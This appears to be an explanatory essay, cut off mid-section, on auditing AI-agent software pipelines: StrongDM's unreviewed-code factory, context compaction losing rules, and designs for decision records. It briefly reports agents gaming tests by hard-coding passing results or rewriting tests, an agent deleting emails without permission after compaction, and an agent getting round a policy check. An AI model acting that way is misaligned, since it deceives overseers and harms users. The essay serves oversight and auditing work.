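# Reconstructing the decisions of automated software pipelines from stored artifacts

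## Software pipelines whose output no person reads

An automated software pipeline is a chain of steps, run largely by AI agents, that turns a specification into released software. People specify what the program should do, then agents plan the work and write, test, review and release the code. Engineers also call this a software factory. When nobody looks at the code, some call it a dark factory, after manufacturing plants that run with the lights off because robots do not need to see.

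Most steps in the chain depend on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, including code, to continue the text it receives. A model's context is the exact text it receives for one output. The model receives nothing else about the task, so it cannot use a design document outside the context. A model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format, such as a request to open a file or run a test. An ordinary program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. An agent is a model running in this loop until it finishes its task or something stops it. A transcript is the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and tool results.

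### One change, from request to release

*Software Factories*, a reference article from the conference organiser AI Engineer, gives the example of a company that wants its reporting service to export reports as CSV without loosening the rule about who may see which report. In an automated pipeline, that change might go through seven steps.

1. A person writes the specification. Authorised users get the agreed columns as a CSV file, and nobody can obtain through the export a report they could not open before. The artifact (any file or record that a step leaves behind) is the specification itself.
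2. A planning agent reads the specification and the existing code and divides the work into tasks. It leaves a plan.
3. A coding agent edits the program. It leaves a code change, which lists the lines added and removed, and a transcript.
4. An agent writes tests and a test program runs them, leaving the test code and a report of passes and failures.
5. A second agent reviews the change and leaves comments and a verdict.
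6. A program merges the change into the main copy of the code once the required checks pass. The history of the code gains a dated entry, and the pull request (the page that gathers the change, the comments and the approval) stays on file.
7. Another program installs the new version for users. It leaves the finished package and a deployment log.

Everything the pipeline has stored about such a run is its archive.

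A pipeline makes a decision at each point where it could have proceeded in more than one way, and there are many such points. If the specification doesn't name the columns, for example, the coding agent has to pick them, and the finished code shows the columns it picked with no sign that there was a choice. AI Engineer advises teams to write approved choices of this kind back into the specification, so that they aren't recorded only in a conversation between a person and an agent.

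In older practice, one of the programmer's colleagues did the fifth step. This is a reading step, in which a person reads an artifact and can question or refuse it. Many companies still have one. For instance, the code-hosting service GitHub has controls that let its cloud agent propose changes but not approve or merge them.

### StrongDM's software factory

The clearest published case of a pipeline whose output no person reads comes from StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling who may use which internal systems. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, set out the rules that people may neither write the code nor review it. McCarthy, then the company's chief technology officer, had started its AI team with two colleagues in July 2025. The programmer Simon Willison visited that October and saw working demonstrations. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s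 AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, wrote that security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to build this way.

McCarthy's first reason is that models improved. He writes that until late 2024, agents that worked on a program for long stretches accumulated small errors until the program collapsed. With a revised version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 model in October 2024, long runs began to "compound correctness rather than error". The ban on handwritten code started as a hunch that the team wanted to push as far as it would go. To explain why people don't read the code, StrongDM's blog describes the company's factory as what happens when "validation replaces code review".

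Ordinary tests were too weak for that job. Agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true", which passes any narrow test that expects "true". An agent can also rewrite a test stored with the code to match whatever the code does. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe a user's whole path through the software, and often stored them outside the codebase. Willison compares this to an outside testing team whose checks the coding agents cannot see. StrongDM also had agents build working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google products, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

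A language model judges the results, and the team reports them as a fraction it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that likely satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs through all scenarios

A fraction suits software whose behaviour varies from run to run, but it doesn't show how failures are distributed across scenarios. If 50 scenarios each run 20 times and 60 of the 1,000 runs fail, satisfaction is 94%, whether three scenarios failed every time or the failures were scattered across all 50.

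Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects to having the same class of technology write code and grade it. Testing is useful because a human tester brings different assumptions and makes different mistakes from the person who wrote the code, and those differences shrink when similar systems do both jobs. McCarthy's account gives no defect rate or comparison with reviewed code that would show how much this matters in practice, and AI Engineer concludes that the account does not demonstrate that quality is preserved at other organisations.

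StrongDM's factory keeps records of agent conversations in a database, which the company released as open-source software. According to StrongDM's *CXDB*, the database stores conversation histories and tool outputs as "turns". Each turn is immutable and carries its own number, the number of the turn before it, and a hash of its content (a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes). Turns form chains, and a chain can fork. In StrongDM's example, a user's request leads to a plan and then a tool call, the first approach fails, and a second branch from the same point succeeds. The database keeps both branches, so the failed attempt remains visible. The product includes a visual debugger for browsing the turns. The two rules forbid reviewing code but do not mention transcripts, so a person could read these records, though nothing in the process requires it.

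It is hard to say whether StrongDM's remaining engineers still follow the two rules in late 2026. On 15 January, three weeks before McCarthy's post appeared, Delinea (2026), a larger seller of access-control software, announced that it had agreed to buy StrongDM. The March announcement of the completed purchase, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026), does not mention the factory. McCarthy has left. A conference biography on Sched lists him as head of a new firm, Diffusion, and says he is working on software factories for "high-consequence settings". Two weeks after the purchase, Delinea and the security-key maker Yubico announced a joint product meant to provide what Yubico (2026) calls "human-gated deployment" for software factories. A named person must sign with a physical key before a high-consequence step goes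 ahead. Early-access customers were to get the product from the second quarter of 2026.

The design has spread regardless. StrongDM lists outside re-implementations of its coding agent. One has separate planning, coding, validating and debugging agents that work towards a satisfaction threshold, and another restores human approval gates. Shrivu, an engineer at a large software company, describes a partial version in *Designing Software for Software Factories*. It keeps human review at certain stages but requires every review to feed back into the system, so that the gate "deprecates itself over time".

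### How common unread code is

Full dark factories appear to be rare. Code that someone has only half read is common.

The most recent figures come from a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports that 47% of respondents work in organisations that rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so in most of these organisations developers review the code as well as the agents.

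Human review is often superficial. In the same survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

Other surveys found similar results. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a survey by TestMu AI, a software-testing vendor, in which 81% of teams said they had merged AI-generated code they did not fully understand and 55% said they review such code manually. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed over 1,100 developers and found that 48% always verify AI-generated code before committing it. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a study of US technology companies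 by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, in which most teams said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line. All three sponsors sell remedies for the problem their surveys describe, and all the answers are self-reported. Company leaders make stronger claims, which are also self-reported. LeadDev cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei saying that some engineers now only edit what AI writes, and Spotify's co-chief executive saying that its top developers had not written a line of code since December 2025.

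Self-reports can also overstate how closely anyone read the code. In *We have a Slopware Factory*, an engineer at the error-monitoring company Sentry asks Junior, the company's agent in the chat program Slack, to remove an abandoned experiment. Junior searches past conversations to work out what the request refers to, changes the code and opens a pull request. The engineer glances at it, clicks "Approve", and lets it merge automatically. "I barely looked at the code," the engineer writes. The job took five minutes of the engineer's time and cost $1.32. A survey would probably count that as manual review, and the archive holds a human approval.

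### What the reading step supplied

When people reviewed code, they caught defects. Seemann (2026) notes in *Releasing AI-generated software* that some research ranks code review among the more effective ways of finding bugs, although some bugs slip past even careful inspection.

Human review also prompted people to ask why a change was made. A reviewer who cannot see the point of a change asks its author, who must explain it or change the code, and the exchange usually stays on the pull request. This matters most for choices about a program's overall structure, which are hard to undo. In Heavybit's *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy, who founded a company that builds tools for AI-assisted development, describes models as strong on bounded tasks but weak on the long-term consequences of architectural decisions.

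Code review also spread knowledge, because at least two people had seen each piece of code. The main worry in Stanford Law School's essay is that agent-written code may well be better than human code, but when it fails nobody will know why, and the people who might have worked it out will have lost the skill because they stopped reading code years earlier. Dark factories are too new for this prediction to have been tested.

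Finally, review by a person recorded who approved the change. Without it, people disagree about who is accountable. In its survey, LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. A signature from a physical key, such as those Yubico sells, can again link a name to the approval. It proves that a particular person approved the step, but not that they read anything.

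Scenarios and satisfaction scores replace human review as the way to catch defects, and they may work well. But without human review, there is no record of why a design choice was made, no second person who knows the code, and no named person responsible for it.

### The case for not reading

The practical argument for reading less is volume. Half of LeadDev's respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. In a simple model from AI Engineer, reviewers can manage six reviews a day, and half of all new changes need a repair and a second review. If four new changes arrive each day, the backlog holds steady at two. If six arrive, the reviewers still accept only four a day, and after five days twelve changes are waiting. At that point, faster agents don't increase output unless the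 organisation finds more reviewers or reviews less.

Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to care about how code reads, chose not to read the code his agents wrote. In a post of 23 July 2026, which Seemann quotes, Martin wrote that this was the only way to benefit from their productivity. He instead surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints": several kinds of test, quality metrics, and mutation testing, which deliberately breaks the code to check whether the tests fail. Seemann adds that Martin has since walked back his use of these constraints, so the post is best taken as his view at the time.

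Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code is correct, then conceded that reading code had never established that either. Programmers misread code, reviewers miss bugs, and people who write tests forget cases without noticing. A process run entirely by models therefore only has to be better than the human one, not perfect. He sees no inherent barrier to that, though he does not claim that anyone has achieved it. His reservations concern the errors that remain. A wrongly calculated discount is easy to correct, but a faulty medical machine can give a patient a fatal radiation overdose, and somebody will then look for a person to blame, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

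Seemann's argument about defect rates is hard to fault, but it does not address the other benefits of having people read the output. A pipeline could produce fewer bugs than any human team and still leave its owners unable to explain any of them.

Explaining a pipeline's decisions is a matter of accountability, which is the ability to determine whether a rule was followed and who is responsible if it was not. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for accountability, and auditing is the examination of that evidence. A pipeline can be auditable even if nobody audits it, and an audit can fail because the evidence never existed.

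Suppose someone discovers, six months after release, that the CSV export showed confidential reports to the wrong customers. No person read the code. The archive holds the specification, the plan, the code change, the transcripts, the test report, the second agent's verdict and the deployment log. Reconstruction means establishing from that archive what the pipeline decided, on what information, why, and on whose authority. The question is how much of this an investigator can recover, and what the pipeline would have had to record to make that recovery possible.

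## Why a complete archive can leave a decision unknown

To explain how the CSV export showed confidential reports to the wrong customers, an investigator has to answer four questions about each decision that contributed to it.

- What did the pipeline do? The code change answers this. The new export function fetches a report without checking whether the customer may open it.
- On what information did it act? The investigator needs the text in the model's context when it wrote the function, and that text may differ from the specification on file.
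- Why did it take this option and not another? The program already had a permission check that the agent could have called.
- On whose authority did it act? Some person or rule let the change through to customers.

An archive can answer some of these questions and leave others open. To find out which, imagine two different histories of the same run, both of which the pipeline could really have gone through. If they would leave the same archive but give different answers to a question, nobody can recover the answer from that archive. Write R(h) for the archive that a history h leaves behind and q(h) for the true answer. After a run with history h, the answer is recoverable only if this holds for every other possible history h′:

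if R(h′) = R(h), then q(h′) = q(h)

If an archive doesn't record the difference between two possible histories, reading it more closely won't show which one happened. An investigator may still have grounds to think one is more likely, but that is an estimate based on how such pipelines usually behave.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do. It distinguishes a full graph of a run, with every step and what it depended on, from a narrower view that only links claims and actions to the evidence for them. Different runs can share the same narrower view, so nobody can rebuild a run from it.

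### The missing retry limit

Suppose an online shop's payment service sends charges to a payment provider. Sometimes the provider takes the money but its reply gets lost, so the service treats the charge as failed and tries again. Because a retry can charge the customer again, the specification allows at most three retries of a failed payment call. Someone asks a coding agent to make payments survive short outages, and the agent removes the limit. During the next outage, the service charges some customers dozens of times for the same order.

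The archive holds the specification, the plan, the code change, a report of passing tests and an "approve" from a review agent, but at least two sequences of events could have produced these records.

In history A, the agent opened the specification, and the line about the limit was in its context when it wrote the change. It removed the limit anyway. In history B, the agent opened the same specification, but the job ran long and the pipeline cut part of the context, including that line, to make room. When the agent wrote the change, nothing in its context indicated that the limit was a requirement.

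| Item | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | At most three retries | Same |
| Plan | Make payment calls survive outages | Same |
| Code change | Deletes the retry counter | Same |
| Test report | All tests pass; none simulates a long outage | Same |
| Review agent's verdict | "approve" | Same |
| Context of the call that wrote the change (not in the archive) | Contains the line about the limit | Does not contain it |

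Investigators can recover what the pipeline did, because both histories contain the same deletion, but they cannot recover the information it acted on. This matters because the two histories call for different repairs. After history A, the company would look at the model and its instructions. After history B, it would look at how the pipeline shortens contexts and whoever set that up.

Storing the exact context of each call would let the investigator tell the histories apart. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* page, the coding agent Claude Code resends the full context with every request, including its standing instructions, the project context and all earlier messages and tool results. If the pipeline had saved the request that produced the code change exactly as the model received it, the investigator could search it for the line about retries.

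Suppose the stored context contains the line stating the limit. The investigator then knows that the model had the requirement available, but not how it affected the choice. The model may have weighed the limit against the goal of surviving outages and given up the limit. It may have treated the limit as applying to some other call. Or the line may have had no effect on the output, which is a real possibility in a long context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models generally underuse information from the middle of the context. All three possibilities would leave the same stored context and code, so those artifacts can't establish the reason for the choice. If the model wrote down a reason, that is further evidence, but its reliability is a separate question.

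Even proof that a piece of text influenced the model would not show that the text was a good reason for the change. The provenance survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes influence from justification. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, as can a false entry in an agent's memory.

### How rules drop out of a context

Engineers call the shortening in history B compaction. In the usual method, which Salle and colleagues describe, the program that runs the agent waits until the context is about 90–95% full. It then has a model summarise the work so far, discards the old context and continues from the summary. Anything the summary leaves out is no longer in the model's context, even if it remains in a file.

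*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which histories like A and B both occurred. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was given an inbox and asked to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue without giving permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction, as in history B. In the other two, the instruction had survived and the agent deleted emails anyway, as in history A. Nobody could tell from the emptied inbox alone which kind of session had produced it.

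A base rate is a poor substitute for evidence because it depends on the set-up. From the same figures, an investigator who knew only that an agent had deleted emails after compaction would put the odds of history B at 28 to 2. But when the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, 13 of the 100 sessions still deleted emails, and in all 13 the agent had the instruction in its context.

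The compaction study by Wang and colleagues also planted instructions of this kind in long conversations, research sessions and tool-using sessions, and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Length made a large difference. In one set of tool-using sessions, about 90% survived in contexts of 10,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the share fell as contexts grew towards 100,000 tokens. Most of the summarising models were small or open-weight, so a pipeline that uses a stronger model may keep more than the average.

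Larger commercial models also drop rules when they summarize earlier work. Salle and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program without its source code while following three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers used only two ProgramBench tasks and had another model judge the summaries. In real sessions between users and coding agents, they found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

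Test results are unlikely to reveal such a loss. Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier, and so more often, hardly affected task scores for the two models with the largest contexts. They argue that an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its files, but this doesn't work for a rule that existed only in the conversation. The retry limit was in a file, so the agent is more likely to recover it. History B still happens if the agent doesn't open the file again, and it has little reason to if it sees no sign that anything is missing.

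A stored transcript may not show which history occurred either. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the company's servers can remove tool results from a conversation before it reaches the model, while the customer's own program keeps the unmodified history. If the agent had read the specification through a tool call, the servers could have removed the retry limit from the context while it remained in the customer's transcript. An investigator who found it there would wrongly conclude that history A occurred.

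The removal may leave a trace. A sample response in the Chinese edition of Anthropic's *context editing* page lists eight cleared tool uses and 50,000 cleared tokens. From those counts, an investigator could tell that the transcript and the context differ, but not which text the servers removed. Other set-ups leave less evidence. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* documentation describes a route on which OpenAI compacts the conversation but doesn't return the compacted version. The customer's program sends the full history again next time, and OpenAI compacts it again. To store the exact context, a team would have to capture it after the last program that can alter it, but on such routes another company runs that program.

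### Rejected options and changing documents

A saved code change records the chosen option but leaves out the alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them, the constraints and the known weaknesses. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for recording more in the notes attached to code changes, calls this missing information the "Decision Shadow". In the retry example, the agent could have raised the limit to ten or lengthened the pause between attempts. The archive would be the same whether the agent rejected these options or never considered them.

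An archive that keeps failed attempts can show some of the options an agent rejected. StrongDM's conversation database preserves abandoned branches, so it would still contain an option that an agent tried and gave up. An option that the agent dropped before trying would appear only if the model wrote about it.

Other gaps appear after the run, when documents change. Suppose the plan for the payment change had linked to a wiki page on payment policy instead of quoting it. Six months later the link works, but somebody has edited the page, and the investigator reads a rule that did not exist when the agent acted. A stored hash of the old page would show that the text had changed, but the old text could not be recovered from it.

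Whether a pipeline permits an action depends on its policy and state at the time, as well as on the action itself. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that checks each action an agent proposes and permits it, refuses it or holds it for approval. In a worked trace, an agent asks to send an email, and under version 12 of the policies the system holds the request for a person to decide. The system refuses the identical request under a stricter policy, or under the same policy if the system's state has changed. An investigator who judges an old action by today's policy can therefore get the wrong answer even with a perfect record of the action.

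### Retries, approvals and missing entries

Agents often fail and try again, or fall back on another tool or model, and a record that keeps only the successful attempt can make a bad run look normal. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that looks up customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, and the agent changed the text and got a person's approval on the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent did its job normally or found a way around the check.

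Retries can also make it unclear what happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026, "What a transcript cannot answer") describes an agent that appears to have sent the same payment instruction twice. The transcript may contain two messages from the agent and two responses that look like tool results. It usually does not show whether the first request reached the payment service, whether the service carried it out, or whether the pipeline received the reply and saved it before a restart. The tool may have run twice, or it may have run once and left two records.

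Jarmak attributes the problem to transcripts putting different kinds of event into one sequence of similar-looking text. She proposes a stream of typed events, with separate entries for the agent sending a request, an outside system acting on it and the pipeline saving the result. In her example, an agent at step 17 asks for a support ticket and the ticket service creates number 8421, but the agent's process dies before it stores the reply. The typed entries show where the record breaks off, and therefore what somebody has to find out before deciding whether to try again. She acknowledges that the systems she draws on show only that typed records are possible, since none of them was part of a controlled comparison with plain transcripts.

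Approvals raise a different difficulty. A deployment log might show that the new payment code went live at 14:05. Fatmi points out that such an entry looks the same in four cases:

- a policy explicitly permitted the action;
- no policy covered it, or the policy was too loose to stop it;
- a person approved it after the system asked;
- the check that should have stopped it failed.

Fatmi concludes that execution logs underdetermine authorisation, meaning that they are consistent with several incompatible accounts of why the system allowed the action. His argument applies the two-histories test to authority, and it depends on the log containing only effects. A log that also recorded the person's approval would distinguish that case from the rest. Fatmi's company makes Faramesh, but the argument doesn't rely on its performance figures.

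Fatmi proposes recording the permission decision itself, together with the action, the policy version and the state of the system at that moment. This record would show whether the action was authorized but not why the agent chose it, since his system deliberately excludes the agent's reasoning. In the retry example, the archive contains an approval from a review agent, but nothing shows whether that agent had the power to approve changes to payment code, or whether a person should have done so.

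An absent entry is ambiguous too. If there is no record of a human review, either nobody reviewed the change or somebody did and the pipeline didn't log it. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of a run's phases that a record covers, but they concede that this measure alone cannot distinguish the two cases, and they treat the problem as open. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help.

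The same ambiguity arises when software must resume after a crash. In a demonstration, Jarmak killed a pipeline just after it had requested that a change be merged and before it had recorded the step as complete. A simple version treated the missing entry as a sign that the merge had not happened, requested it again and reported success. A more careful version made the request only once, marked the run as failed and requested human intervention. Jarmak considers the second outcome more reliable because it preserved the uncertainty. Investigators face the same problem when they read an archive with a missing entry. They can look for evidence outside the pipeline, such as the payment provider's records, but they shouldn't treat a missing log entry as proof that nothing happened.

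### When nobody can tell whether a rule was kept

Nian and colleagues build these problems into a general framework. They begin with the result that an audit should deliver, a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit and c is its execution context. This context is broader than the text a model receives and includes circumstances such as earlier attempts and approvals. The finding ν is either "comply" or "violate", r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part requires the system to have a particular property, and these properties are the framework's five dimensions.

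| Dimension | Part of the verdict | Auditor's question | In the retry example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | What happened? | The code change shows the whole deletion |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | In what circumstances? | Nothing shows whether the pipeline compacted the context or retried a failed review |
| Policy checkability | ν | Can anyone decide whether the action kept the rule? | Yes for the limit itself, since the code contradicts the specification |
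| Responsibility attribution | r | Who was responsible? | A review agent approved the change, but nothing shows who gave it that power |
| Evidence integrity | σ | Can the auditor trust the record? | Nothing would reveal a later edit |

A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. It can also look better than it is on a single dimension, so Nian and colleagues separately measure whether an entry exists and whether it is usable. If a log has an entry for every database query but omits the query's terms and the data returned, its coverage is perfect, but nobody can reconstruct what the agent looked up.

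Nian and colleagues' framework limits audit findings to structural rules, which a program can check mechanically, such as a requirement that a user approve a certain tool before an agent uses it. Checking a record against such a rule can have three outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable. Undecidable means the record lacks something the rule depends on, so no auditor could tell from it whether the rule was followed.

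Their Proposition 1 states when this happens. Let π be a rule, L the record and F the set of fields that the rule needs, such as a time or a name. Collect all the fields that an auditor can recover from L about the steps that bear on the rule, and call that set G. The auditor can decide the rule only if every field in F is also in G. If even one is missing from every relevant step, then

π(L) = ⊥

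where ⊥ stands for undecidable.

Suppose a company requires that someone other than the requester approve any change to payment code before it is merged. To check this, an auditor needs five fields: the files changed, the requester, the approver, the time of approval and the time of the merge. The pipeline records all of them except the approver, for which it writes only "approved". Even with 10,000 merges logged this way, the auditor cannot tell whether any given change to payment code followed the rule, because the entry would be the same whether the requester or a colleague approved it.

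Omitting the approver's identity from the log also prevents an auditor from checking three other rules: that no agent approves its own work, that approvers have had the required training, and that nobody approves changes after leaving the company. If the company has ten rules and only these four depend on the approver's identity, the auditor can check the other six, no matter how many more merges are logged in the same format.

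Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and the proof follows almost directly from the definition. The result is useful in practice because a team can compare its rules with the format of its records before the pipeline runs and find out which rules it will never be able to enforce afterwards.

The framework's inventors acknowledge that it does not cover rules that require judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. They also acknowledge that their supporting experiments use tools they built themselves, and that they have not yet audited a single deployed system along all five dimensions.

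The verdict also doesn't include why the agent chose one option over another. A perfect record could show that the coding agent removed the retry limit, that this broke the specification, that a particular person had authorised the review agent to approve it, and that nobody had altered the evidence since. That may be enough to decide who is responsible, but engineers who want to prevent it from happening again still wouldn't know why the agent removed the limit.

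### Whether to store everything

One reply is that storage is cheap, so a pipeline should keep everything and let investigators search through it. juri.dev's *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* makes this case well. Code preserves the result of a decision, and its version history preserves what changed and when, but the reasoning used to be in people's heads. Now it is in agent sessions, along with the prompts, dead ends and corrections, and it tends to disappear when the session ends. The post argues that keeping those sessions and making them searchable preserves the reasoning. Its author is building a product that captures sessions, but the point holds without the product.

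A pipeline can preserve every context without using much storage, at least for text. An agent resends the whole conversation with each call, so in a job of 200 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, the requests total 20.1 million tokens. But almost all of each request repeats the one before. The pipeline could save only the additions, which total 200,000 tokens, and a record of exactly what was removed whenever the context was shortened. That would be enough to distinguish history A from history B.

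Many gaps in the record come from carelessness. A pipeline could easily keep failed attempts, old versions of documents and the names of approvers.

An archive can't contain evidence that no step in the pipeline created. If the agent never recorded the alternatives it rejected, or a provider compacted the context on its own servers, there is no file to keep. The approver's name will also be missing if the merge program never prompted for it.

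The volume of a complete archive can also make it hard to find the records that matter. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that tools for monitoring agents already show very detailed events, but that reviewers still have to work out which actions, files and checks matter for a particular conclusion. Someone investigating the duplicate payments could have every event from the run and no indication that the one that mattered was the compaction two hours before the code change.

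Keeping everything has bigger drawbacks than the disk space it takes up. Jarmak warns that indefinite retention creates an uncontrolled cost and an uncontrolled "audit surface", and that a central store of traces can expose sensitive relationships between users, agents and actions. A payment agent's contexts, for example, may well contain customers' names and purchases. Nian and colleagues accept that full records can conflict with privacy laws that require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and they don't claim to have resolved the conflict. They favour selective recording, with fields chosen to fit the rules an auditor will have to check. In a test of their tool, checking and recording each action before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond.

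Selecting what to record has its own risk, because the team has to guess which questions people will ask later. A payment company might record approvers but forget document versions. Nian and colleagues write that if a field is missing from every entry and left no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can recover it. A pipeline therefore has to record the options, inputs, versions and authority behind a decision when it makes the decision.

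## Recording a decision when it is made and protecting the record

A decision record is a structured entry that a pipeline writes when it makes a choice. It states the options, the inputs and the authority for the choice. Programmers kept simpler versions long before agents wrote code, such as the architecture decision record, a short note on one design choice that Michael Nygard proposed in 2011. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) says these notes usually give the context, the decision, the alternatives considered and the consequences, and that they are the rarest of the standard documents in research software projects. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) draws on a notation called Questions, Options, Criteria, which sets each design question beside its possible answers and the criteria for judging them. In Aporia, a programmer and an agent edit the same list.

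Such notes work well in a team because a colleague can ask the author about anything the note leaves out. Nobody can do that with the agent that removed the payment service's retry limit. The model keeps no memory of the run, so if someone asks it months later why it removed the limit, it composes a new explanation. Jarmak distinguishes this from re-evaluating the choice against the inputs the pipeline recorded at the time. The record therefore has to contain enough information for that re-evaluation.

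### The fields of a decision record

Each input needs a version number or a hash. Jarmak points out that a reference to the "current repository state" is not enough, because the state will change before anyone reviews the decision. If an input is too large or too sensitive to copy into the record, the record can hold the address and hash of a protected copy. For a search, the record can hold the exact query and the identity of each result.

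The record should store the agent's exact context in its own field, because an agent can open a file and later lose part of it from the context. It should also include the model version, the version of each rule in force, and any alternatives the agent stated and rejected.

The authority field needs more than "approved". *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) separates a proposed change from a person's decision on it. The proposal lists the change, any unresolved claims, any conflicts and any waivers it would need. The decision record gives the outcome, the person who decided, the authority that person claimed, the policy that applied, the reasons and the waivers granted. A change with an unresolved conflict can be accepted only with a waiver that the policy allows. Deleting the retry counter conflicted with the specification, so if the pipeline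 had detected the conflict, this scheme would have required a named person to waive the limit.

If the payment pipeline had kept decision records, the one for the retry change might have looked like this.

| Field | Entry | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 318, step 9, first attempt | Pipeline |
| Inputs | Payment specification version 7, the plan, and the payment code before the change, each with its hash | Pipeline |
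| Exact context | A stored copy of the text the model received, with its hash | Pipeline |
| Options considered | Remove the limit, or raise it to ten; three attempts are too few for a long outage | Agent |
| Choice | Delete the retry counter | Pipeline, from the code change |
| Model and rules | Model version, standing instructions version 12, merge policy version 4 | Pipeline |
| Authority | A named engineer requested the task; the review agent approved the merge; merge policy version 4 doesn't mention payment code | Pipeline |
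| Result | The test program ended with exit status 0; the merge went through at 14:04 | Pipeline |

The exact context field distinguishes the two histories because its stored text contains the line about three retries only in history A. Every other entry, including the inputs, could be identical in both. The pipeline has to keep the text as well as its hash, because a hash can't be searched for that line.

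The authority field shows that the policy did not cover whether a review agent may approve changes to payment code. A pipeline that filled in this field before merging could have stopped and asked someone.

An agent can list its options only if it notices that it has a choice. The coding agent in the CSV example may pick the export's columns without noticing that it is making a decision, so a pipeline that relies on agents to report their decisions will miss many of them. Jarmak instead ties each record to a step that the pipeline can detect, defined as the smallest step in which one actor receives a defined input and produces something that another component uses. A single record covering a plan, three tool calls, an edit and a check would be too coarse to show where an error entered. A record for every token would make the decision hard to find among thousands of events.

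*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) proposes capturing the whole session and picking out the decisions later. In its example, which also concerns retries, an engineer interrupts an agent to warn against retrying at fixed intervals, because all the waiting requests would then hit the recovering service at once. The agent changes the design. When the change enters the project's history, a small program called a post-commit hook saves the session, marks the interruption as human steering and links it to the change. Four days later, someone asks why the team chose this design over a queue. The system gathers the relevant turns, and a model writes an answer that cites the turn and the change behind each claim.

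With automatic capture, nobody has to write documentation. Capture works in this example because the engineer stated the reason. If neither the engineer nor the agent had mentioned a queue, the model would have had no turn to cite, and a fluent answer about why the team rejected one would have been a guess.

### Observations and interpretations

When a program ends, it returns a number called its exit status, and by convention zero means success. Suppose a test program returns 1 and the agent writes that a dependency is missing. The exit status is an observation, and the claim about the dependency is the model's interpretation of it. Jarmak warns that if the pipeline stores both as ordinary messages, later readers may treat the interpretation as if it came from the environment.

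The typed events she proposes for interrupted actions also keep these two apart. A "test finished" event might hold the command, the exit status and the hash of the tested code. A "model statement" event would hold the sentence and a reference to the test result it interprets. In the payment run, the archive would then contain an exit status of 0 and, separately, the agent's claim that payments now survive outages. An investigator could follow the reference from the claim to the test and see that no test simulated a long outage.

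If a pipeline holds events in memory and saves them in batches, a crash can erase the events that would explain it. Clocks on different machines may disagree, so each event should include a reference to the event that led to it, rather than only a timestamp. The event format also needs a version number so that readers can tell when a field is missing only because an older format stored the information differently.

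The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI, an industry standard, provide common names for events such as model calls and tool use, which let one company's tool read another's records. The conventions don't require enough detail to reconstruct what information a program had at each step, so a team may have to add fields for versions, contexts and authority.

### A hypothesis before the commit

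Recording when events happened can also help show why an agent made a change. In *Making Software Meaningful*, Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent made a change to test a hypothesis it already had or made up the justification afterwards. An ordinary list of tool calls doesn't distinguish these cases. They propose that the system commit a change (save it in the project's history) only when the agent has tied it to a hypothesis formed in advance.

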